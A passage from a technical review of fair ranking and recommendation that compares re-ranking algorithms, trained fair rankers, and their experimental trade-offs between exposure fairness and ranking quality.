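Long lists usually have many orderings close to the threshold, so the loss can be tiny. Lu and colleagues tested the method on a program that maximises revenue while keeping relevance above a set share of its maximum. On random data, with 500 items for 50 places and a relevance floor of 95 per cent, the method took 0.011 seconds and came within 0.03 per cent of the best revenue. Gurobi took 0.337 seconds to solve just the linear relaxation.

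They then ran a 19-day field experiment covering 329.3 million visits. Revenue was 1.80 per cent higher and purchases 1.55 per cent higher than under the marketplace's existing scoring formula, which its engineers had tuned extensively. The marketplace has used the method since January 2023, so a ranking program with a quality floor can run live at large scale.

### When each price needs only a sort

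Lu and colleagues' method is fast because revenue and relevance use the same weight for each position. For any multiplier on relevance, sorting items by revenue plus the multiplier times relevance gives the best list. Tkachenko and colleagues show that this works whenever every objective multiplies item values by the same decreasing position discount.

Biega and colleagues' unfairness score does not have this form, because it adds up absolute gaps between attention and need. A platform would therefore have to run the Hungarian algorithm or something similar for each penalty weight. That is realistic for 100 candidates, but for 4,000 candidates, if every position in the ranking counts, each run could take tens of billions of steps.

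Squaring the gaps would solve this. If a candidate needs d units of attention to reach their fair share and a place brings w, the squared gap is w² − 2dw + d². The totals of w² and d² are the same for every ordering, so minimising the squared gaps means maximising the sum of d × w. If the platform also uses its attention weights as the discount in its quality measure, it can sort candidates by 2d plus their gain times the Lagrange multiplier on the quality limit. This rule resembles the controller that Kletti and colleagues tested, which adds a bonus for candidates who have fallen behind. However, squaring changes the standard of fairness by giving large gaps more weight.

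A platform can also avoid searching for the shadow price during each query. *Online Ranking with Constraints* (Shah, Soni and Chevalier, 2017) computes prices offline from time to time and uses them directly in live ranking. Tkachenko and colleagues train a model to predict each user's prices from their characteristics. Both approaches suit constraints that behave similarly from day to day. In amortised fairness, the right price also depends on balances that change with every ranking, so a stored price can soon be out of date. A predicted price may also produce a list below the threshold, so the platform would need to check the ratio and raise the price if the ratio is too low.

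### Choosing 100 candidates in advance

Biega and colleagues kept their program small by giving it only 100 candidates. They took the k most relevant candidates, where k is the number of places that count towards quality, and filled the rest with those owed the most attention. Including the k most relevant ensures that at least one list meets the quality threshold.

This shortcut failed in some of their tests. When all the attention goes to first place, k is 1, so the program can choose only from the most relevant listing and the 99 owed the most attention. If none of the 99 is relevant enough for first place, the program has to put the most relevant listing there again. Measured quality stays perfect, and unfairness grows by the same amount with every search.

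The failure can last a long time. Listings that are not relevant enough for first place get no attention, so their deficits keep growing and they keep their places among the 99. More relevant listings accumulate deficits faster and eventually displace some of them. In a Boston test that repeated one search 20,000 times, this displacement began only around the 17,000th search at one threshold.

The ranking got stuck because listings were selected by need before their relevance was checked. The full program would have avoided this as long as any other listing in Boston was relevant enough for first place. In this test, the platform doesn't need a solver. It can keep every listing whose gain is at least θ times the best listing's gain, then put the one owed the most attention first. This takes one pass through the data and gives exactly the same answer as the program.

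Healy checks relevance first for longer lists too. For each place, he works out the lowest relevance an item could have there for the list to meet the threshold, assuming the rest of the list is as good as possible. He can then rule out placing any less relevant item there without losing a list that meets the threshold. In the three-candidate example at θ = 0.94, the best list with C first has a ratio of 0.908, so C cannot come first, though it can come second.

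### Filling the list from the top

Healy's re-ranker, CO\*IR, then fills the list one place at a time. It gives each place to the candidate with the least attention per unit of relevance, as long as the list can still meet the threshold. It produced 8,000 re-rankings of 10,000 items in 2.9 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, or less than 0.4 milliseconds each.

This approach does not always find the fairest list. In round two at θ = 0.90, C has had the least attention for its relevance, and C-A-B passes, so the method puts C first. C-B-A would fail, so A must come second. The resulting list, C-A-B, has an unfairness score of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.908. The integer program would return B-C-A, which is fairer (0.40) and better for the searcher (0.949). Healy compared his method with exhaustive search on lists of about 30 items, but the comparison was too small to show how much fairness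 the method usually loses.

### Swapping neighbours

*Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes another approximate method, PermR, built for the classified advertising platform Avito. PermR raises revenue from paid promotions rather than fairness, but its integer program has much the same form. Seven constraints protect relevance and other qualities, such as safety from fraud. One of them covers relevance in the top five places.

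PermR starts from the platform's existing ranking and swaps neighbouring items. While the list meets every constraint, PermR picks pairs at random, favouring those in which the lower item is much more lucrative than the one above it. If a swap breaks a constraint, PermR tries to repair it with the next swaps. After a set number of steps, it returns the most lucrative list it found that met all the constraints.

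Avito allows 0.05 seconds for this step. For lists of 50 items, the results were:

| Method | Time per query (seconds) | Revenue gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, HiGHS solver | 3.257 on average | 6.9% |
| Exact, MOSEK solver, 1 thread | 1.963 on average | 6.9% |
| Exact, MOSEK solver, 12 threads | 0.612 on average | 6.9% |
| PermR, 750 steps | 0.038 at most | 4.3% |
| PermR, 2,500 steps | 0.111 at most | 5.5% |

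The exact solvers were fast enough for lists of up to about 20 items, but most of Avito's lists had 50. Across 27,000 logged queries with lists of various lengths, exact solutions raised expected revenue by 4.1 per cent, while PermR raised it by 2.6 per cent. In a 14-day live test on about 56 million queries, PermR raised revenue by 2.0 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.4 points. The gain ranged from 6.0 per cent for home and garden to 0.8 per cent for furniture, which was within the margin of error for that category.

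The running times are useful evidence for fair re-ranking because its program has the same variables and the same form of quality constraint as Avito's. They suggest that finding an exact solution can take too long even for 50 candidates, although a program with one constraint may be easier to solve than Avito's, which has seven.

The 63 per cent figure does not apply to a series of fairness re-rankings. Avito's revenue from one query is separate from its revenue from the next, but a fairness gap left by one ranking stays in the balances, and a later ranking may correct it or make it worse. An approximate method could therefore do better or worse over a series than on a single list.

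PermR's constraints also differ in that Avito requires each measure to be at least as good as in its existing ranking, which resembles setting θ to 1. PermR can still reorder the list because that ranking does not maximise any one of those measures. A list already in order of relevance cannot be reordered without losing ranking quality, so a fair version would have to allow some loss.

The swaps would also need a different selection rule. In the five-place attention model, moving a candidate from 30th place to 29th does not change the unfairness score, so a method that accepted only swaps that immediately reduced the score would never bring that candidate to the top. The rule could instead favour moving candidates who are owed more attention above those who are owed less, just as PermR favours more lucrative items.

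### Who can afford a solver?

Healy objects that fair re-ranking often depends on proprietary software and heavy computing, which small operators may not be able to afford. He could not get funding for Gurobi's cloud service, so he compared CO\*IR with exhaustive search on small lists instead. He argues that such methods favour large, centralised companies, even though fair ranking is supposed to reduce winner-takes-all effects.

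Free software removes part of this barrier. In Avito's tests, the open-source solver HiGHS found the same revenue gain as the commercial solver MOSEK, but it took about 1.7 times as long as MOSEK on one thread and five times as long as MOSEK on twelve. A small site with short lists or few searches may be able to accept that delay. Others can use CO\*IR, which is also free, or the Lagrangian method, which needs only a sorting or assignment routine. The expohedron method, which also needs no general-purpose solver, is an option for popular queries that recur with the same candidates.

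## How much fairness have experiments gained, and at what loss?

In experiments, the amount of quality lost to make rankings fairer has depended heavily on how the relevance scores are spread. Where many candidates have equal or nearly equal scores, re-rankers have removed most of the measured unfairness with little or no loss of quality. But re-ranking has sometimes changed nothing when scores fall steeply, even with a loose limit on lost quality.

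### The 2018 experiments

Biega and colleagues first tried the integer program on three artificial lists of 100 candidates. Relevance was the same for everyone in the first list, fell in equal steps in the second and fell exponentially in the third. They repeated each search many times and compared the program's rankings with the original order and with a plain sort by attention owed.

With equal relevance, the value of θ made no difference, because swapping tied candidates does not lower ranking quality. When all the attention went to first place, the candidates took turns there, and the unfairness score returned to zero every 100 searches. The size of the gain follows from the definitions. Each candidate deserves 0.01 of the attention from each search, so a fixed order adds 1.98 to the unfairness score every time. Under rotation, the score rises to 50 halfway through each cycle and then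 falls back to zero. Any percentage reduction of this kind therefore depends on how long the test ran. Compared with a fixed order, rotation cuts unfairness by only 9 per cent after 10 searches, but by 49 per cent after 50 and by 98 per cent after 1,050.

When relevance fell in equal steps and first place received all the attention, the program was fairer than the original order only at thresholds (θ) below 0.8. This is puzzling because, if 100 scores fall in equal steps, at least the top 15 candidates have at least 80 per cent of the best gain, so they could have taken turns in first place at θ = 0.8. Biega and colleagues do not explain why this did not help.

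With exponentially falling relevance scores, thresholds of 0.5 or more changed nothing when only first place received attention, but every threshold below 1 worked very well when the top five places received it. With five places, attention fell at almost the same rate as relevance, so the original order was already close to fair. The program changed that order only occasionally, when candidates below fifth place had built up a large enough deficit of attention.

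The tests on real data used Airbnb listings in Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' ratings as the relevance scores. One series repeated the ranking by overall rating 20,000 times. Another cycled 3,000 times through seven rankings, by cleanliness, location and other ratings. Airbnb ratings cluster near the top of the scale, so the results resembled those for items of equal relevance.

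When the Airbnb listings stayed in order of relevance, unfairness grew by the same amount with every search. With θ at 0, it did not grow significantly. Stricter thresholds gave results in between, except where preselecting only 100 candidates caused failures. Results were better still in the series with seven rankings, where even θ = 1 did very well. The separate ratings had more ties at the top than the overall rating, and a listing that ranked low in one ranking could rank higher in the next.

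Hosts may have to wait a long time for this kind of fairness. If nearly 4,000 Boston listings take turns in first place and nobody looks further down, each listing is first only about five times in 20,000 searches.

The program often lost less quality than θ allowed. In the Boston tests that assigned all attention to first place, the quality ratio stayed at 1 while listings tied at the top took turns in that position. The ratio fell once less relevant listings were owed enough attention to displace them, then occasionally returned to 1. Biega and colleagues published these results as graphs without summary figures, so they give no figure for how much quality was lost per gain in fairness. Their StackExchange test, with about 20,000 queries and 500 answers ranked for each, showed the same relative trends.

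### The largest gap against the sum of gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues compared the 2018 program with DistFaiR, which minimises the largest individual gap rather than the sum of the gaps, and with a linear program based on Singh and Joachims's randomised rankings. Every method had to keep at least 80 per cent of the DCG of the top ten places. The researchers assumed that attention follows DCG's discount over those ten places and is zero below them.

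One dataset had 6,197 doctors from the review site RateMDs and 60 queries such as "short wait time". Another had about 13,500 Wikipedia articles and 49 queries from the 2021 fair-ranking track of the TREC benchmark series. The other two were artificial, with 200 people and 16 queries each. The table leaves out the artificial set in which everyone had almost the same relevance. A negative figure means unfairness rose.

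| Dataset | Method | Fall in largest individual gap | Fall in sum of gaps | Fall in largest group gap | DCG kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ratings | DistFaiR | 69.8% | −0.4% | 62.2% | 85% |
| Doctor ratings | 2018 program | 28.3% | 5.7% | −7.9% | 89% |
| Doctor ratings | Linear program | 3.4% | −0.3% | 27.0% | 97% |
| Wikipedia articles | DistFaiR | 68.8% | 6.1% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2018 program | 68.8% | 7.6% | 49.0% | 100% |
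| Wikipedia articles | Linear program | 17.5% | 4.4% | 45.7% | 100% |
| Artificial, varied relevance | DistFaiR | 62.0% | 28.0% | −36.1% | 88% |
| Artificial, varied relevance | 2018 program | 61.4% | 45.4% | 38.5% | 92% |
| Artificial, varied relevance | Linear program | 2.0% | 1.3% | −139.4% | 98% |

On the doctor ratings, DistFaiR reduced the largest gap far more than the 2018 program did, but it lost 15 per cent of DCG, compared with 11 per cent for the 2018 program. The two methods had the same budget but lost different amounts of quality, so the test doesn't show how they compare at equal loss. Each method also did best on the measure it was designed to improve. Measured by the sum of gaps, DistFaiR's rankings were very slightly less fair to the doctors than the original rankings.

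No method changed the sum of gaps much for the doctors, probably because the test had so few queries. Balagopalan and colleagues tuned the methods on half of the doctors and queries and tested them on the other half. About 30 test queries left about 300 places in the top ten for roughly 3,100 doctors, so most doctors could get no attention in any ordering.

On the Wikipedia articles, DistFaiR and the 2018 program tied, and no method lost any measurable quality. Each article is either relevant or not, so many are equally relevant. The two programs also tied on the artificial set with nearly equal relevance, where both cut the largest gap by 82.5 per cent without losing any DCG.

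The linear program's poor results are weak evidence about randomised rankings in general. The program applied an exact fairness condition to the top candidates of each list and returned the original order whenever no solution existed, so it could not make the partial improvements that the other two methods could.

Group fairness sometimes worsened while individual fairness improved. DistFaiR widened the largest group gap by 36 per cent on the artificial data set with varied relevance, and the 2018 program widened it by 8 per cent on the doctor ratings. These results are consistent with Balagopalan and colleagues' proof, which shows only that the group gap cannot exceed the largest individual gap.

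The doctor experiments also used unusual relevance scores. A small language model compared each query with patients' reviews of a doctor, and the doctor's score was the average match. The model scored every doctor for every query, so doctors of other specialities also got scores for "best dentist". Balagopalan and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on these scores and on how many candidates the program may reorder, which they set at 50 after tuning. Not all the differences between methods were statistically significant.

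They also varied the threshold θ on the doctor ratings and on the artificial set with varied relevance. As expected, unfairness was lower at lower thresholds on both. In these tests they counted attention as harmful when the query was unflattering, since a doctor gains nothing from coming first in a search for "rude". On the artificial data, a re-ranker that treated all attention as good left more unfairness at the same threshold than one that accounted for the query's tone.

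### Knowing every user in advance

A platform that sends out a marketing email knows all the recipients before it builds any of their lists. Yang, Xu and Ai (2023), in *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking*, use this knowledge in a method called VerFair. The platform first decides what share of all attention to reserve for fairness. Each item's guaranteed minimum is its share of total relevance multiplied by the reserved attention. VerFair then builds the lists in four steps:

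1. Starting from the bottom of the lists, set aside just enough places to supply the reserved attention.
2. Fill those places one position at a time across all users, giving each user the most relevant item that still has part of its minimum to come.
3. Fill the remaining places with each user's most relevant remaining items.
4. Sort each user's list by relevance.

The second step fills the lower positions, so Yang and colleagues argue that sorting can only move those items up, which preserves the minimum. Filling one position for every user before starting the next also leaves a wider choice of items for the higher positions. A method that completes one user's list at a time may already have used up the items that suit a later user best.

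Yang and colleagues traced full curves of fairness against quality on three datasets: 15,400 users and 1,000 items from Yahoo, 11,172 users and 855 businesses from Google Local, and 10,000 users and 100 films from MovieLens. Each user got a list of ten items. They compared VerFair with the 2018 integer program and with FairCo, a controller that raises the scores of items that have fallen behind.

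At the same level of fairness, VerFair gave better rankings than either rival over the top three places, whether attention was equal across all places, fell with DCG's discount or fell with the square of that discount. Over all ten places, its ranking quality was similar to FairCo's or slightly worse. VerFair mostly moves the loss in ranking quality to lower places, which is a real gain only if users rarely look that far down the list.

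VerFair's lead over the integer program comes partly from having more information, because the program handled users one at a time without knowing who would come next. Yang and colleagues also measured fairness by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is not the measure the program minimises. It compares the whole distribution of attention with the distribution of relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. VerFair's speed advantage is clearer. On the Yahoo data, it built 1,000 lists in 0.2 seconds, while the integer program took 147 seconds.

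Among Yahoo items with similar average relevance, those that divided opinion got more attention than the others when the platform reserved only part of the total attention, because VerFair could show them to the users who liked them most. This advantage largely disappeared under the strictest setting, in which the platform reserved all of it. On MovieLens, methods that enforced fairness for every film lost much more quality than methods that enforced it only between the five film companies.

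### When does fairness cost users nothing?

The claim that producers can be guaranteed exposure without loss to users comes from a setting with one recommendation per user and far more users than producers. *Equity by Design* tests longer lists. Its parameter γ (gamma) sets the guaranteed exposure as a fraction of the most that every producer could be guaranteed at once. When γ is 0, the platform ignores producers' exposure, and when γ is 1, it makes the worst-off producer's exposure as high as possible.

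With one recommendation per user, average user benefit stayed almost flat on all three datasets as γ rose. With five or ten recommendations it fell, more steeply with ten. At γ = 1 and ten recommendations, users lost 15 to 25 per cent of their benefit, depending on the dataset. A weaker guarantee may reduce user benefit much less. In a smaller test with 500 users and 500 Amazon products, normalised user benefit was 0.95 at γ = 0.5.

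The flat line for single recommendations is weaker evidence than it looks. MovieLens has 943 users and 1,680 films, so one recommendation per user cannot cover every film. If the test used the whole dataset, the highest possible minimum exposure was zero, and the guarantee imposed no constraint at any value of γ. The Amazon data is a harder test, because with 10,000 users and 10,000 products, every product gets some exposure only if each is shown to exactly one user. The experiment tested the effect of list length but not the other half of the original claim, because none of the datasets had many more users than producers.

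*Equity by Design* attributes the result to how varied users' tastes are. If their favourites are spread over many producers, a platform can usually find someone who would have chosen a neglected producer anyway, but if most users want the same few producers, some of them must get a worse match. Longer lists increase the loss because each additional place already holds a less relevant item.

A guarantee can even increase sales when stock is limited. In a simulation where each item could be sold only once, moderate guarantees often raised the share of items sold because fewer users competed for the same popular products. A simulated rise in sales value is less convincing because the experiment assigned higher values to less popular items.

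*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) gives two points on the trade-off curve for each of several re-rankers, using data from the games shop Steam. One of its several inequality measures, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when all publishers' games get equal average exposure and approaches 1 when one publisher gets all the exposure. The original recommendations scored 0.87. CPFair, a re-ranker that balances fairness to users and providers, lowered this to 0.54 while losing about 12 per cent of accuracy, and to 0.39 while losing about 21 per cent. By this measure, fairness improved more per percentage point of accuracy lost in the first step than in the second.

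### Why the results are hard to compare

Even at a similar loss of accuracy, the choice of fairness measure can decide which method looks fairest. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* tuned eight methods to keep about 90 per cent of the original accuracy and compared their fairness on several measures. On beer reviews, with breweries as the providers, whether FairRec or ElasticRank looked fairer depended on the measure. FairRec is a re-ranker that guarantees providers a minimum exposure, while ElasticRank is one that weighs each gain in fairness against the usefulness lost.

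| Measure | FairRec | ElasticRank | Fairer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (lower is fairer) | 0.666 | 0.683 | FairRec |
| Shannon entropy (higher is fairer) | 7.97 | 8.03 | ElasticRank |
| Entropy index, stress on the least exposed (lower is fairer) | 0.89 | 1.22 | FairRec |
| Entropy index, stress on the most exposed (lower is fairer) | 1.95 | 1.56 | ElasticRank |

The last two rows both use the generalised entropy index, but with different settings. One setting averages the logarithm of the ratio of mean exposure to each brewery's exposure, so breweries that hardly anyone sees add a lot. The other averages the square of the ratio of each brewery's exposure to the mean, so a few dominant breweries add the most. Neither setting is more correct. A platform worried about invisible small breweries would choose FairRec, and one worried about dominant breweries would choose ElasticRank.

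Technical details can matter as much. The logarithm is undefined for a provider with no exposure, so the calculation adds a tiny amount to every provider's exposure. In one run on the Steam data, raising that amount from a trillionth to a millionth of the mean reversed the order of two methods.

The TREC fair-ranking track also changed its unfairness measure between 2019 and 2020, as Visser (2022) describes in *Investigating fair rankers under the expected exposure framework*. Visser warns that the 2020 dataset is too small to support general conclusions.

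"Ninety per cent of quality" also means different things in these studies. Biega, Balagopalan and their colleagues used the system's own scores to compare each new list with the original. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* measured accuracy against the games, products and beers that users had chosen. If the system's scores predict users' choices poorly, a re-ranker can lose 10 per cent on the first measure and much less on the second.

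The attention models and cut-offs differ as well:

| Study | Places with attention | Places that count towards quality |
|---|---|---|
| Biega and colleagues | First only, or first five | First only, or first five |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | First ten | First ten |
| Yang and colleagues | All ten | First three, or all ten |
| *Equity by Design* | Every place equally | Every place equally |
| *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* | First 20 | First 20 |

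The users in all these fairness experiments were simulated. A formula fixed how much attention each position in the ranking received, so no user could lose patience, click further down or go to another site after seeing a worse list. In some cases the users' preferences were simulated too. For the Yahoo data, Yang and colleagues trained a model on a random 1 per cent sample, used its predictions to fill in the missing ratings, and then judged the rankings by the completed ratings.

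## Is it better to re-rank or to train a fair ranker?

A re-ranker takes the model's scores as given. The main alternative, called in-processing, builds fairness into the model's training, so that sorting by its scores gives a fairer list. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* argues that a re-ranker cannot change what the model has learned, so it may miss the best ranking quality available at a given level of fairness. The paper adds that a re-ranker needs everyone's group label whenever the system is in use, while a trained ranker needs the labels only during training. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) also argues that post-processing generally achieves fairness by reducing relevance, because it handles fairness separately from learning the scores.

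The objection about labels applies only to some re-rankers. Group limits and exposure floors need group labels, and the law may restrict a platform's access to them. Biega and colleagues' program uses no group labels, because it compares the attention each candidate receives with that candidate's own relevance.

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* presents KSO-RED, a method that trains a recommender on two losses. The first falls as normalised DCG rises. The second is the squared gap between two groups' average exposure within the top K items, and a weight C sets how much it counts. In one set of results with K = 50, raising C from zero to 100,000 cut the exposure gap by 32 per cent and lowered normalised DCG by 0.9 per cent. With K = 200, the gap fell by 65 per cent and normalised DCG by 1.2 per cent.

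These results do not show whether training a fair ranker is better than re-ranking, because every method compared was a trained ranker. The experiments also measured exposure from the items' scores rather than their positions in the list. If two items, one from each group, score 2 and 1, the measured gap in exposure is 0.46. If training moves the scores to 1.1 and 1.0, the gap falls to 0.05, although the order is the same and searchers see no difference. Some of the measured gain may therefore not change the exposure that items receive.

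The paper's theorem shows only that training approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer help. A very different model may be better, so the theorem doesn't support the paper's further claim that in-processing guarantees the best available trade-off.

### Putting the program inside training

*End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches in a method called SPOFR (Smart Predict and Optimize for Fair Ranking). A neural network scores the items for a query. Singh and Joachims's linear program then turns the scores into a probability for each item in each place, keeping every group's average exposure within a bound, δ (delta), of the overall average. Training adjusts the network to reduce the regret, which is the difference in DCG between this result and the best fair mixture of orderings the program could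 have returned if it had known the true relevance.

The program's solution jumps from one mixture to another as the scores change, so regret has no useful gradient for training. SPOFR avoids this problem by solving the program twice for each training query, first with the true relevance, then with twice the predicted relevance minus the true relevance. Training then raises the network's scores for items that the first solution places higher than the second does.

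Training on regret does not penalize errors that leave the fair list unchanged. Suppose the network underestimates all three women in the six-applicant example by 0.10. If the constraint fixes the women's total attention exactly, and DCG uses the same weights as the attention model, the program returns the same mixture as before and the regret is zero. Ordinary training penalizes every scoring error, so it would still adjust the network to correct this one.

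Kotary and colleagues tested SPOFR on lists of 20 loan applicants and lists of 20 web pages, using simulated clicks as training data. At similar levels of fairness, it gave higher DCG than FULTR and DELTR, which add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. It also kept expected unfairness within δ on every query, which neither of the other models did. The penalty applies to average unfairness across queries, so a gap that favours one group on one query can cancel an opposite gap on another.

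SPOFR still needs group labels, because its linear program runs on every search. It also gets slower as lists get longer. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* classes SPOFR as post-processing because it relies on a separate estimate of relevance.

Measuring how much joint training contributes to SPOFR's results requires comparing SPOFR with the same linear program applied to an ordinary model's scores, rather than with penalty-trained models. Kotary and colleagues prove that the true relevance scores are optimal under any fairness constraint of this kind. Joint training can therefore help only to the extent that the scores are wrong, and a platform with accurate scores could train its model in the ordinary way and re-rank afterwards with no loss.

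### Why separate scores are not enough

In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) reverse the first objection, arguing that most trained rankers cannot reach the best trade-offs. These rankers score each item separately and then sort, which is enough to maximise DCG because each item contributes separately to the total. Fairness between groups also depends on which other items are in the list, and a separate score cannot take that into account.

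Their counterexample has just one type of item in each group, and both types are equally relevant. Suppose that each list contains three equally relevant job applicants, with DCG's discounts of 1, 0.63 and 0.50 as the weights of the three places. Unfairness is the difference between the women's average weight and the men's:

| Applicants in the list | Women first | Men first | Lone woman or man in the middle |
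|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, two men | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Two women, one man | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The model must either score women above men in every list or score men above women in every list. Each choice is less fair than the other on one of the two lists, and neither produces the fairest order, which puts a woman between two men in one list and a man between two women in the other. Every order has the same DCG, so a re-ranker could return the fairest one even at θ = 1.

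If everyone gets the same score and ties are broken at random, unfairness still averages 0.29. Singh and colleagues prove that no other way of randomising the scores is optimal either. If each applicant's score is an independent random draw, all the members of one group will sometimes rank above everyone else. A ranker that reversed those lists whenever the reverse was fairer would do better.

The proof for random scores assumes that each list is judged on its own. A random shuffle gives every applicant the same exposure on average, so it would be perfectly fair here by Singh and Joachims's standard of expected exposure. Much current work on training uses that standard. For example, *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to train random scoring models on any loss that is a smooth function of expected exposure. The proof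 does not rule out an optimal model of that kind.

How much separate scoring loses depends on how similar the groups are in relevance. In a simulation with nine items per list, the loss was greatest when both groups were equally relevant and only fairness counted. It shrank as quality got more weight, and disappeared when the groups differed so much in relevance that quality alone determined the order.

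### Beam search against scoring models

Singh and colleagues then measured the shortfall on artificial lists of eight items. The items came in five types, with relevance from 1 to 5 and alternating group membership. The lists were short enough that the researchers could check all 40,320 orders of each and find the best combination of quality and fairness. They also tried all 120 ways of ranking the five types by a fixed score, and trained a Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place by a random draw that favours items with higher scores. Both the trained model and the best fixed scores fell clearly short of the optimum. The two did about equally well, so poor training does not explain the shortfall.

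Two quick re-rankers came closer to the optimum. The greedy one fills the list from the top. At each position, it compares the most relevant remaining item from each group and takes the one that gives the better combination of quality and fairness so far. It was near the optimum when quality had more than half the weight, but did worse when fairness had more, because an early choice can rule out a balanced list later. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial lists. With a width of 4, it extends each of its four lists in two ways, once with the best remaining item from each group, and keeps the best four of the resulting lists, of which there are up to eight. It stayed closer to the optimum than the greedy method but still missed some of the fairest lists.

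The test with data about real people used records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Each defendant's violence score, from 1 to 10, served as the "relevance", and the groups were African-American and white defendants. Nobody gains from a high place in such a list, so the data are useful only for testing the algorithms. On lists of ten, beam search matched or beat the Plackett–Luce model over most of the range.

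That comparison was not quite even, because the re-rankers used relevance predictions from gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small models, while the Plackett–Luce model was linear. Better predictions could therefore explain some of the difference. But the methods gave similar results when only quality counted, which suggests that the linear model ranked defendants by relevance about as well.

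On film ratings from MovieLens, whether re-ranking beat the scoring model depended on the predictions it used. A linear model explained only 9 per cent of the variation in ratings, and re-ranking with its predictions did no better than the scoring model. Gradient boosting explained 11 per cent, and re-ranking with those predictions outperformed the scoring model.

Singh and colleagues also looked at fairness across many lists, which is closer to amortised fairness. Using the artificial items, they compared the best fixed scores with a linear program that computed all the lists together. Removing unfairness completely lowered quality by about 12 per cent of the maximum with the fixed scores and about 1 per cent with the program. But the program's solutions cannot all have been optimal, because the fixed scores did slightly better when quality had 80 or 90 per cent of the weight.

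All these results assume that the re-ranker is given the items' relevance or can predict it well. They also cover only two groups, and they count a list as fair when the groups' average of relevance times place weight is equal, whatever their average relevance. If fairness instead meant attention in proportion to relevance, the shortfall could be larger or smaller.

### Two different restrictions

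The case for training and the case against scoring are compatible, because each holds a different part of the system fixed. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* assumes a re-ranker that must work with scores from a model trained without regard to fairness. Singh and colleagues assume a trained model that must score each item without seeing the others. A system can avoid both restrictions, as SPOFR does:

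| Approach | Fairness shapes the scores | Order depends on who else is in the list | Group labels needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, then a group-fair re-ranker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary model, then equity of attention | No | Yes | No |
| KSO-RED | Yes | No | No |
| SPOFR | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A platform with good relevance scores and access to any labels it needs has little reason to retrain its model for fairness. Re-ranking can use the whole list and lets the platform change the fairness standard or θ quickly. Training makes more sense if the platform cannot use group labels on live searches, or if its scores are poor in ways that training on fair lists would correct.

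Re-ranking has another advantage for amortised fairness, because a fixed score cannot reflect how much attention a candidate has already had. The simple controller that Kletti and colleagues tested also sorts by a score, but it avoids this problem by updating each item's bonus after every search.

### Candidates who never reach the re-ranker

Large platforms usually build a list in two stages. A fast retrieval method first picks a few hundred candidates from the whole catalogue, and a more accurate model ranks only those. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that the first stage can produce an "irrecoverably unfair" set of candidates, for example by leaving out small businesses whose relevance it underestimates.

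The integer program has no variable for a candidate whom retrieval leaves out, so that candidate gets no attention at any value of θ, even θ = 0.

Suppose a fourth candidate, H, is as relevant as B in the three-candidate example, but retrieval always leaves H out. With relevance now split among four people, H deserves about 0.26 of the attention from each search, or 1.04 units over four searches. The program doesn't count H, so it still computes an unfairness score of zero for the four lists that gave A, B and C exactly the right totals. Once H is counted, the shortfall of 1.04 is matched by a surplus among the others, so the true score is at least 2.07 however the lists are ordered. If retrieval included H in one of the four searches, ranking H first would provide 0.6 units of attention, which is still 0.44 too little.

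*Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) shows that shuffling the retrieved items does not correct for uneven retrieval and can make exposure more unequal. Suppose three users each see one song. Retrieval offers J and K to the first user, J and L to the second, and only J to the third. If K and L are the better matches for the first two users, sorting by relevance shows each song once. Choosing at random shows J twice on average, and K and L 0.5 times each.

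A fair ranker trained for the second stage has the same limit, since it can only sort the items that retrieval passes to it. The remedy is to change retrieval. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* proposes selecting enough relevant items from each group, with statistical guarantees that hold however the data are distributed. A platform can also check for the problem by keeping balances for everyone who matches a query, including those retrieval left out.

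### Correcting the scores after training

Some methods from 2026 leave the original model unchanged and learn a correction to its scores. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small neural network called PFA, with about 2,100 parameters, to a trained recommender. PFA takes the model's internal descriptions of the user and the item and outputs a number to add to the item's score. It is trained to balance normalised DCG against unequal exposure, both between groups of providers (the brands or brewers behind the items) and within each group. The platform then ranks items by their corrected scores, without solving an optimisation program.

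Li and colleagues compared PFA with both trained rankers and re-rankers, so their results also bear on the wider dispute. These are the figures for Amazon beauty products, with brands as the providers:

| Method | Type | Normalised DCG | Gini coefficient (lower is fairer) | Coefficient of variation (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.1000 | 0.726 | 2.07 |
| SDRO | Trained ranker | 0.0935 | 0.631 | 2.17 |
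| CPFair | Re-ranker | 0.0932 | 0.643 | 1.56 |
| PFA | Score correction | 0.0943 | 0.628 | 2.25 |

PFA had the best accuracy of the three fair methods and the lowest Gini coefficient. But only CPFair improved on the original model's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean and rises sharply when a few brands dominate. By this measure, exposure was more uneven under PFA and SDRO than under the original model.

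Neither training nor re-ranking was consistently better. SDRO was slightly ahead of CPFair on accuracy and the Gini coefficient with the original model, but CPFair was ahead on both with LightGCN. CPFair moved exposure from the most visible brands to groups of less visible ones, but much of it went to a few brands within those groups, which the overall Gini coefficient doesn't show.

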